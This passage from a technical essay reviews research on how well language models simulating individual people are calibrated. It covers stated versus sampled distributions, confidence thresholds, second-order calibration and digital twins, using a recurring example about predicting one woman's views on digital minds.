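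Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a knowledge-to-simulation gap, because the models described a group's opinions better than they could produce answers in the right proportions. The error was 9% (GPT-3.5) to 44% (Claude 3 Opus) higher for the strings of answers. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because thirty answers rarely reproduce a distribution exactly, and even a perfect sampler would have had an error of 0.115. A string of answers also differs from repeated sampling, because the model has its earlier answers in context and can balance them out.

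The gap seems to persist in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models still described a population better than they simulated it. Models trained to reproduce human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers built the distribution from simulated individuals but last when they asked it to describe the distribution directly. So an engineer who uses an ordinary assistant as a simulator should probably ask it for a distribution, but sampling may work better if she has trained the model to answer as people do.

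Both studies concern groups, where a survey shows the true distribution directly. The woman will vote only once, so nobody can check a distribution predicted for her this way. A model may also be able to recall a published result for a group, such as 60% holding some view, but no such percentage exists for her. The advantage of stated distributions could therefore be smaller for individuals.

### Sounding sure and being consistent

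A simulator might give its prediction in ordinary prose and write that the woman "would certainly" or "might well" vote for protection. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such wording matches how consistently a model answers. They took a response from a model, collected 20 more responses to the same question, and counted how many agreed with each claim in the original. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive the wording of each claim was on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a claim was then

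1 − |decisiveness − consistency|

If the simulator writes that she would certainly vote "yes" but only 70% of the other responses agree, the claim scores 0.7. The researchers averaged these scores so that each level of consistency counted equally. A model that always sounds certain gets scores equal to its consistency, which average 0.5 over the range from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is a useful reference point.

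The 16 models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, and the questions covered facts, mathematics and common sense. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often sounded certain even when their answers varied a great deal. With the best of several short requests to express uncertainty for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu, Yona and colleagues also designed longer prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence, and these improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

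Their results for Tulu 3 help show where the problem comes from, because its developers released versions from successive stages of post-training. When it wasn't asked to express uncertainty, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 after learning from example answers, 0.40 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.38 after a final round of reinforcement learning. With the best requests, it scored 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 at the same stages. Later training therefore made the model slightly better at hedging on request but no better at hedging unprompted. The versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 without this post-training weren't more faithful overall, so we can't attribute the whole problem to post-training.

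Faithfulness is the earlier consistency check applied to words, so it can't show whether a prediction about the woman is right. To find that out, we need to compare confidence with correct answers.

Stated confidence often does badly in that comparison. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in their own answers than in the same answers supplied by a user. Models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when they came from the user but as much as 60% when they came from the model, and confidence generally didn't separate right answers from wrong ones clearly. If this carries over to simulators, the 85% in the example may be partly due to the model having just written "Yes". The engineer could test this by presenting "yes" as someone else's guess about the woman and asking the model how likely it is to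 be right.

Stated confidence also tends to bunch at the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), GLM-4-32B gave 81.4% of its answers the highest confidence rating, 5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave it to 71.2%. DeepSeek's ratings were still somewhat informative, averaging 4.64 for correct answers and 4.15 for incorrect ones. But if a simulator gives the top rating to its predictions for most people, nobody can use the rating to decide which of those predictions to double-check.

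### Whose confidence the number describes

Moral questions complicate this because they involve at least three kinds of confidence. The woman might be only 55% sure that digital minds deserve protection. The simulator might assign a 95% probability to this being her position. The model's own answer, given outside the role, might strongly favour protection. If the engineer tells the model to answer as the woman and then asks "How sure are you?", a good imitation should produce her 55%, which is the wrong number for deciding whether to trust the prediction. The engineer needs to tell the model to drop the role and then ask how likely the prediction about her is to be correct.

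Even with a clear question, a model may confuse its own opinion with the one it is supposed to report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) tested ten models on sentences in which a named speaker believes that something is, say, "likely" or "doubtful". The models were asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. When the sentences concerned matters nobody could check, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the most common human interpretations better than the average person did.

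The researchers then used claims that were well known to be true or false. The six best models gave numbers averaging 7.0 percentage points lower when the claim was false, even though someone who calls a claim "likely" expresses the same belief either way. The difference was much larger than for people and varied greatly with the wording, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". In a larger set of 400 claims, nine of the ten models again showed a significant difference, of between about 6 and 17 points.

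The models, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, are now old, and the claims were trivia. Moral questions could be harder or easier. If the effect carries over, a simulator whose underlying model favours protecting digital minds would overestimate how firmly the woman holds her view if she is in favour, and underestimate it if she is opposed. The direction of the bias would depend on the model's own opinion, so predictions about everyone would be skewed the same way. Changing the temperature wouldn't remove the bias, because it makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without shifting them towards "yes" or "no".

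### A simulator that answers only when it is confident

A practical use of confidence is to decide when a simulator should leave a question to the person. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built such a system for 88 people who do paid online surveys. GPT-4o received each person's answers to 25 demographic questions and three short surveys on topics such as crime, immigration and ethics. It then predicted their answers to 43 further questions from the same sources, on a seven-point scale. The model's confidence was the token probability of the number it predicted. If confidence was above 75%, the simulator answered for the person. Otherwise, the question went to the person. The researchers collected people's own answers in both cases, so they could measure the error on every question.

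| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70.36% | 1.22 |
| Simulator answered | 51.1% | 88.82% | 0.97 |
| Left to the person | 48.9% | 51.03% | 1.47 |

Without the threshold, the average error would have been 1.22 points. The threshold lowered it by 0.25 points, or about 20%, but left almost half of the questions to the person. Confidence did track error, since the predictions that the system held back were about 50% further off than the ones it used.

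Still, the 88.82% can't have been calibrated. The token probability is the model's probability for one exact number on the scale, so a calibrated simulator would have matched the person's answer exactly in 88.82% of these cases and missed in 11.18%. To produce an average error of 0.97, those misses would have had to average 0.97/0.1118, or 8.7 points, but the largest possible miss on a seven-point scale is 6. Even if every miss had been that large, at least 16% of the answers would have been wrong. Most misses were surely smaller, so the real proportion must have been a good deal higher.

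GPT-4o's token probabilities were useful for ranking its predictions but too high to take literally. This may be partly because the model first wrote a summary of the person and then filled in the answers one after another, so each probability was calculated as if the summary and all the earlier answers were correct. The measure was also rather strict, because if the model had split its probability evenly between 6 and 7, the person would have been asked the question even though the prediction could hardly have been more than a point off.

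The gain from the threshold may also be a little overstated, because the researchers chose 75% by looking for a value that kept the system both accurate and useful. Some answers may also have been easy to predict because nearly everyone agrees on them. If the simulator was more confident on those questions, the threshold would lower the error even if confidence did not reflect how well the simulator modeled a particular person.

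### What accuracy leaves out

Most studies of simulated individuals report only accuracy. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had models predict how the 2,058 people in their data set would respond to a set of behavioural experiments and a shopping exercise, given each person's other answers. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy was the share of correct predictions. On numerical ones, a prediction lost credit in proportion to its distance from the person's answer. People reproduced their own answers about two weeks or more later with 81.72% accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.72%, which the researchers put at 87.67% of that figure.

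The ratio makes the simulator look better than it is, because random guessing scored 59.17% on this measure. People's consistency with themselves was only 22.55 percentage points above random guessing, and the simulator was 12.55 points above it, or 56% of that gap.

The 81.72% isn't a strict ceiling either. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86% of the time and departs from it at random. Two of her answers will agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), but a simulator that always predicts her usual answer will be right 86% of the time. If all of the Twin-2K-500 questions were yes-or-no and people's answers varied at random, the true ceiling would be between 82% and 90%, reaching 90% if everyone were equally inconsistent on every question.

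Accuracy alone also can't show whether the simulators were confident when they were wrong. One question asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of their simulated counterparts did. The simulators may have been wrongly certain that nearly everyone would accept. But a simulator that gave each person a 55% chance of accepting would also answer "accept" for everyone if it always gave the more probable answer. Toubia and colleagues ran all but one version of their simulators at temperature zero, which picks the most probable token each time, so sampling those versions repeatedly would not have revealed the difference.

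### Does more evidence about a person change confidence correctly?

A good simulator should become more confident as it receives more evidence about someone, but only as much as its predictions improve. Two studies of patients' treatment choices tested how GPT-4, a 2023 model, used a growing number of examples. Both used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from statistical models of real patients' answers. These choices are probably more regular than those of real patients.

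In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 605 synthetic patients, who each chose between pairs of donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would function well, how long they would function poorly, and how soon the patient could get them. The researchers gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and asked it to predict another and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

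| Choices shown | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79 |

Average confidence stayed within about a point of accuracy throughout. It stopped rising after three choices while accuracy rose by another 1.8 points, but that increase is well within the margin of error. This is surprisingly good for stated confidence, which does badly on factual questions. However, GPT-4 could have matched average accuracy by giving the same number for every patient, as the base-rate predictor did. Its confidence would be useful only if it were higher for the patients whose choices it predicted correctly. Cheng and colleagues say that calibration needs further work.

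In the other study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic cancer patients who chose between treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4 predicted 53% of choices correctly after five examples, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 64% after ten examples and then levelled off. In separate experiments with 28 examples, it was about 70%.

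The same number of examples was therefore much more informative in one setting than in the other. A simulator that stated 79% confidence after seeing five choices would have been about right for the kidneys and 26 points too high for the cancer treatments. The studies differ in their patients, attributes and prompts, so we can't say which of these made the difference. But a simulator's confidence should depend on how informative the examples are for the question at hand, not just on how many there are. For predicting someone's views on digital minds, a long survey that never touches on the topic may be less informative than one letter about pigs.

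### A calibration curve for individuals

For a fuller check, researchers can group predictions about individuals by confidence and plot how often each group was correct. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) does this, and appears to contain the only such curve from 2026. The data were reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site. A model received 3 to 72 of a user's earlier likes and dislikes and predicted whether the user would like or dislike another comment. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 users.

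The researchers tested two small models from the Ministral 3 family, released in December 2025, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They took each model's probabilities for the tokens "1" (like) and "0" (dislike) and divided each by their sum, as in the example above. They compared the models with a trivial predictor that uses the share of likes in the user's history as the probability of another like. They also trained both models further on the same task (fine-tuning), using reactions from 3,247 other users.

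| Predictor | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3B after fine-tuning | 70.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.006 | 0.162 |

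Before fine-tuning, the larger model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. It was more accurate than the smaller model but worse calibrated, because its confidence had grown more than its accuracy. Neither model beat the trivial predictor, and all three would have done worse than an even simpler predictor that gave every comment a 61% chance of a like. About 61% of the reactions in the data were likes, so this predictor would have had an accuracy of about 61% and a Brier score of about 0.24.

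As the 8B model received more of a user's reactions, its accuracy rose and its confidence fell. This narrowed the gap between them because the model had been overconfident, but we don't want a simulator's confidence to fall as it learns more about someone. Part of the rise in accuracy may also have come from differences between users, since only the more active ones have long histories, and the trivial predictor improved with longer histories too. After fine-tuning, both accuracy and confidence rose with longer histories.

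Fine-tuning nearly eliminated miscalibration on this task. It also added resolution, which relabelling can't do. Because the 8B model's ECE is 0.006, almost all of its improvement from the base rate's 0.24 to 0.162 must come from separating likes from dislikes. The result shows that token probabilities can be excellent estimates of what individuals will do, at least when the model has trained on tens of thousands of similar cases.

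These were small models, and most of the comments were in Luxembourgish, which few training texts use. A larger model might need less help. Schwager and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was 68.7% accurate without fine-tuning. They didn't measure its calibration because Google doesn't provide its token probabilities, but they could have used repeated samples or a stated probability instead.

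It is also unclear how much of the fine-tuned models' resolution came from knowledge of the individual users. The training and test data had no users in common, but they may have shared comments, because many people can react to the same one. The models may therefore have learned from other people's reactions that almost everybody disliked a comment in the test data. Giving the models a stranger's history in place of the user's own would show how much their predictions depended on the user.

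## Whether a wide spread of answers shows ignorance about the person

Suppose a simulator answers the question about digital minds a hundred times as the woman, and sixty of the answers are "yes". Her letters may have shown that she wavers, or they may have shown so little that the simulator is averaging over people who fit what it knows about her, most of whom have firm views. More letters would help in the second case, but they can't remove her own wavering.

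### Three groups with the same 60%

Let p be a person's own chance of answering "yes" on a given occasion, and let Y be 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Take everyone who fits what the simulator has read about the woman. The variance of their answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E is the average over these people. E[p(1 − p)] is within-person variation, which is large when individuals often change their answers. Var(p) measures how much the chance p differs from person to person. The simulator can't identify which of these people the woman is, so Var(p) measures its ignorance about her.

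Here are three imaginary groups in which 60% of all answers are "yes":

| Group | Each person's chance of "yes" | Within-person variation | Ignorance about the person | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0.6 for everyone | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Divided | 1 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The total variance is the same in every row because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the overall chance of "yes". Here that chance is 60%, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The spread of a simulator's answers therefore can't show how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance about the person, even when the 60% figure is perfectly calibrated.

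In real groups, the spread probably comes partly from differences between people and partly from individuals varying their own answers. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, as people did on some controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, within-person variation would be about 0.12, or half of the total.

Ignorance about the person is also different from disagreement in the population. The public might split 60–40 on digital minds, while nearly everyone who writes about pigs and pain the way the woman does is in favour. A simulator that has read her letters could then be fairly sure of her answer. The spread of answers across the public is the right measure of its uncertainty only if it has read nothing useful about her.

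### What a second answer reveals

*Experts Don't Cheat* proposes a way to measure a model's ignorance, based on the idea that looking at a neighbour's exam paper can help a student only if she doesn't already know the answer. The method is to train the model on pairs of answers and measure how much its prediction of one answer changes when it is given the other.

For the woman, the pair would be her answers to the same question on two occasions. If she belongs to the wavering group, the chance of a second "yes" after a first "yes" is still 60%. If she belongs to the divided group, it rises to 100%, because nobody in that group changes their answer. In the mixed group, it rises to 75%, because someone who has answered "yes" probably comes from the half with a 90% chance of saying "yes".

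The measure of this change is the pair covariance:

pair covariance = P(both "yes") − P("yes")²

If a person answers "yes" with probability p, two independent answers from that person are both "yes" with probability p². Averaging over the group gives E[p²], and subtracting the square of the average p leaves Var(p), the ignorance term in the formula above.

| Group | P(both "yes") | P("yes")² | Pair covariance |
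|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Divided | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

An engineer can get the same number from the model's predictions before and after it is given a "yes". She multiplies the original probability by the increase. For the mixed group, this gives 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.09.

*Experts Don't Cheat* uses this to define a stricter kind of calibration. Ordinary calibration requires a model's stated probability to equal the average of the true chances across all the cases it can't tell apart. Second-order calibration also requires the model to report a variance equal to the actual variance of those chances. A second-order calibrated simulator would report 60% for both groups, with a variance of 0 for the wavering group and 0.24 for the divided group.

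Researchers can check this by testing a model's predictions of pairs of independent answers, which they can observe, even though nobody ever observes a person's true chance. According to the paper's main theorem, if a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense when it predicts these pairs, its single-answer probability and pair covariance are second-order calibrated. Conversely, every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

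The reported variance V also limits how wrong the stated probability can be. If a model is calibrated on pairs, the true chance differs from the stated one by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. For example, if such a simulator gives 60% with a variance of 0.0005, the person's true chance is between 50% and 70% in at least 95% of such cases. With a variance of 0.09, the 95% bound on the error is more than 100 percentage points, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible chances.

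The method worked well on ambiguous photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The researchers trained networks on two labels per photograph and compared each network's reported variance with its actual squared error. They also tested the common alternative of training eight networks separately and treating their disagreement as a measure of ignorance.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
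|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

For the harder task, the researchers added more possible labels and scrambled the middle of each picture. The eight networks made much larger errors but disagreed no more than before, presumably because they all failed in similar ways. For the same reason, agreement among several simulators of the woman wouldn't show that they predict her views accurately.

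The researchers also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. The pair method detected the model's false statements at least as well as common alternatives. But it sometimes gave confidence values above 1, which a calibrated model would never do. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over every possible pair of sentences. Both tests used small networks from 2024 or earlier, and neither involved predicting a particular person.

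### Why both answers have to be hers

Suppose the engineer has only one answer from each person, as in most opinion polls, and makes pairs by matching people with the same profile. In both the wavering group and the divided group, both members of a pair answer "yes" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), because each answer is a separate draw with a 60% chance of "yes". The pair covariance is therefore zero in both groups, and collecting a million more such answers wouldn't change that. *Experts Don't Cheat* cites a general result that data with one answer per case can't reveal the gap between stated and true probabilities unless we make assumptions about the true ones.

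In the photograph experiment, the two labels came from different people, which was correct because the networks were learning how people in general label a photograph. A simulator trained on two strangers' answers to the same moral question could similarly learn how unsure to be about the way the public splits, but it wouldn't learn how unsure to be about the woman.

Her two answers also have to be independent. Suppose everyone in the wavering group remembers their first answer half the time and repeats it. Both answers will then be "yes" in 48% of pairs instead of 36%, and the pair covariance will be 0.12. The method would wrongly count half of the within-person variation as ignorance. Leaving a longer gap between the questions reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which causes the opposite error.

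For her reflective view, the pair would have to be two conclusions that she reached by reflecting twice, separately, from the same starting point. She can't provide these, because she can't forget the first reflection before starting the second. Pairs of real answers can therefore measure a simulator's ignorance about what she would say now, but not directly its ignorance about what she would conclude on reflection.

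### Confidence tracks disagreement better than error

Ordinary language models haven't had this training, but their stated confidence might still reflect how little they know. Dillion, Liu and colleagues tested this on moral questions in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026). They collected ratings of 144 short scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) rated the same scenarios and then stated their confidence in each rating from 1 to 7. A model's error was the distance between its rating and the average human rating.

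The researchers also used an international survey about family life and gender roles, with 36 main questions and respondents in 32 countries. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) predicted the average answer to each question, for each country and for all countries together, and stated their confidence in each prediction.

The table shows how confidence correlated with disagreement among people and with the model's error. Both correlations should be negative if a model is less confident about divisive questions and about questions it gets wrong.

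| Model | Task | Confidence and disagreement | Confidence and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Moral scenarios | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Moral scenarios | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5 | Moral scenarios | −0.44 | −0.02* |
| GPT-4.1 | Averages by country | −0.15 | −0.04* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Averages by country | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | International averages | +0.03* | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | International averages | −0.48 | −0.39 |

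*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-5 was clearly less confident about scenarios that divided people, but its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the average. GPT-4o-mini was more confident when its rating was further from the average, and so was GPT-4.1 on the international averages, although that result rests on only 36 questions. GPT-3.5 and Llama did better, since their confidence was weakly or moderately related to their error.

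The result also depends on how we measure error. When Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the whole distribution of human ratings, its confidence predicted how accurate the distribution was. The correlation between confidence and total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place, was −0.39. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was +0.28, so its distributions tended to be less accurate when it was more confident, even though its confidence was mildly useful for judging its estimates of averages. GPT-4o-mini's confidence was unrelated to the accuracy of its distributions.

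GPT-4.1's confidence was also more useful for comparing countries than for comparing questions. Across the 32 countries, its average confidence and average error correlated at −0.42. Llama's correlation was −0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries.

The wording of the prompt in the scenario experiment makes GPT-5's result less damning. The prompt asked each model how ethical it rated the scenario, then how confident it was in that rating, but didn't ask it to predict what people would think. A model could reasonably be sure of its own moral judgment and still be far from the public's. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the survey prompts did ask for predictions of people's answers, and GPT-4.1's confidence was no better there.

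### Half a million predictions about individuals

All of those predictions concerned averages. Dillion and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B predict the survey answers of 16,000 individuals, 500 from each country. They told the model each person's sex, age, country, education, employment and religion, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The model answered as that person, and the prompt then told it to step out of the role and rate its confidence that it had modelled the person's answer accurately.

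The researchers could compare 547,419 predictions with real answers. Predictions correlated with real answers at 0.28, and confidence correlated with error at −0.14. Confidence tended to be lower when predictions were further off, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in error (0.14²).

Even this weak relationship might not reflect any knowledge of individuals. As with the confidence threshold that Chan and colleagues used, it could arise because Llama was more confident about questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and those answers are easy to predict. A stricter check would test, within each question, whether the model was more confident about the people it got right than about those it got wrong.

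The correlation was stronger across countries, at −0.46. But average confidence ranged only from 3.89 to 4.19 on the seven-point scale, while average error ranged from 0.69 to 1.14 points. The confidence ratings alone therefore gave little sign that the model was much worse at predicting people in some countries than in others.

### Models can describe disagreement when asked

The models did better when the researchers asked them directly how much people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the real figures at 0.53, and the older models' estimates at 0.32 and 0.35. Repeated sampling reflected disagreement poorly. For each scenario, Dillion and colleagues collected 500 ratings from a model and compared their distribution with people's. They also asked the model to state the proportion of people who would choose each rating, or to state a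 mean and standard deviation from which they could build a bell-shaped distribution. The table gives the total variation distance from the human distribution, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | 500 separate ratings | Stated proportions | Stated mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

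Every model described people's disagreement better than it reproduced it, as Meister and colleagues found for opinions in general. The best format varied by model. GPT-5 did best with stated proportions, while Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did much better with a mean and standard deviation. Averaging the two kinds of estimate left GPT-5 at 0.27 and improved GPT-4o-mini to 0.31.

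On the family survey's international distributions, asking the models to state proportions reduced GPT-4.1's error from 0.52 to 0.13 and Llama's from 0.55 to 0.24. Pooling Llama's predictions for thousands of individual respondents gave an error of 0.37, which was less accurate than asking it one question about the public.

These results suggest that a wide stated distribution often reflects knowledge of how people disagree on the question, rather than knowledge about the woman.

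### Adding facts and watching the prediction

A researcher can test how much of a simulator's spread comes from ignorance about the person by having it predict each person's answer twice, once with few facts about them and once with more, and comparing both predictions with the real answer. If the spread came partly from ignorance and the added facts are relevant, the predictions should become narrower on average and more accurate.

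For yes-or-no questions, the two changes should also be the same size. When a calibrated simulator gives a probability q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is also the variance of the answer it predicts. The average of q(1 − q) is therefore the Brier score we would expect if the simulator were calibrated, and we can compare it with the actual score.

Suppose a simulator gives everyone 0.6 before it reads their letters. Afterwards, it gives half of them 0.9 and half of them 0.3.

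| Situation | Average q(1 − q) | Real Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the letters | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After, if 90% and 30% of the two halves answer "yes" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After, if 60% of each half answer "yes" | 0.15 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the simulator uses a pattern in the letters that has nothing to do with people's answers. Its predictions narrow exactly as much as they would with real knowledge, but they become worse. Someone who looked only at the spread would think the letters had helped.

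The test needs many people because a single relevant fact, such as the letter about souls, can properly widen the distribution for one person.

A test is harder to interpret when the spread stays the same after new facts about the person are added. The remaining spread might reflect variation in the person's own answers, the new facts might be irrelevant to the question, or the simulator might have failed to use them. Fitting a simple statistical model to the same facts can help separate these explanations. If the simple model predicts people's answers much better than the simulator does, the facts were informative and the simulator failed to use them well.

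### Twenty decisions about kidneys

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran the accuracy half of this test in *Who Gets the Kidney?* They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two patients needing the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier, predicted 20 of each person's choices, first with no information about the person and then after seeing that person's other 20 choices. The researchers also fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to each person's 20 choices.

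| Model | Accuracy without past choices | Accuracy with 20 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

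Four language models improved and four got worse, and the average change was close to zero. With 2,640 predictions per model, changes of a point or so could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of almost six points and DeepSeek-V3's similar loss are probably real. In a version where people could also choose to flip a coin, six of the eight models improved, by 0.7 to 7.1 points.

The small neural network's result of 82.4% shows that people's choices were not too erratic to predict. Without the statistical models, we might have concluded that they were. The network learned from the same 20 choices that the language models were given, so the language models failed to use information they had.

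Dickerson and colleagues rightly conclude that 20 examples are enough to personalise predictions in principle, but much of the missing information was about people in general. In another experiment, the team trained models on choices pooled from all 132 people, without identifying who had made which choice. A pooled neural network reached 76.6% and a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen 3 14B reached 76.7%. These figures come from a somewhat different split of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gap between the language models and the best statistical model came from general preferences, and perhaps six points came from individual differences.

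The result also differs from those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 predicted synthetic patients' kidney choices better when given a few examples. Those patients chose for themselves and followed statistical rules, which probably made their preferences easier to infer.

Dickerson and colleagues measured accuracy in this test, not spread, but another of their experiments suggests that the models' answers already varied too little to narrow much further. They gave each model the same 14 choices between patients 60 times, at a temperature of 1. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own usual choice much less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such consistent answers would be reasonable if the models could predict individuals well, but Llama predicted individuals' choices correctly only 56%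 of the time before it saw their past choices.

After fine-tuning on people's choices, the models began to choose the coin flip, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin flip. So a simulator can learn how often people are undecided without learning which people are undecided about which questions.

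### Twins that vary less than people

A narrow set of answers can be as misleading as a wide one. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies comparing members of the Twin-2K-500 panel with their "digital twins", simulators that each imitate one person. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The 1,784 participants answered new questions on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

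The researchers also varied how much information each twin had, so this is another test with added facts. Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation shows whether the twins' answers put people in the right order on each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
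| None, with GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

GPT-4.1's correlation without personal information is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic ones made no detectable difference to accuracy, but it helped the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might put both at 3, while twins with all the facts might put them at 3 and 5. The order is now right, but each prediction is still one point off.

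On average, the full twins were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252). Peng and colleagues compare the model's default answer to a prior belief and the personal facts to evidence, and argue that the twins stay too close to the prior. They may be right, but a good forecaster with weak evidence would also stay close to her prior. To see how strong the evidence was, the researchers trained a separate standard machine-learning model for each outcome, using the same personal facts and up to 650 other people's answers to the question itself. The average correlation was still below 0.29. The hundreds of earlier answers apparently contained limited information about the new ones.

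With evidence this weak, similarity among the twins isn't necessarily a fault. The twins' best guesses should vary less than people's answers do, just as the base-rate predictor's guesses don't vary at all. The mistake is to treat each guess as certain. At a correlation of 0.20, even well-scaled guesses would account for only 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.20²). The other 96% has to appear as uncertainty about each person, so a well-calibrated twin would give the woman a distribution with about 98% of the standard deviation of the whole population's answers.

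A single answer from each twin can't show that uncertainty, and the usual scoring methods don't reward twins for showing it. When Peng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which removes nearly all the variation in a twin's repeated answers, accuracy rose slightly to 0.752 and correlation rose to 0.232. The twins became more certain and scored higher without any new information about the people they represented. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than GPT-4.1, didn't do better overall.

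## What happens to calibration when the question is unfamiliar

An engineer can check a simulator's confidence only on questions that people have already answered. Suppose she collects thousands of answers about meat, medicine and inheritance, finds that the simulator is overconfident, and adjusts its confidence levels until they match the answers. Then she asks it about digital minds. Whether she can trust the adjusted confidence levels depends on how this question differs from the ones she used to adjust them.

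### Three kinds of distribution shift

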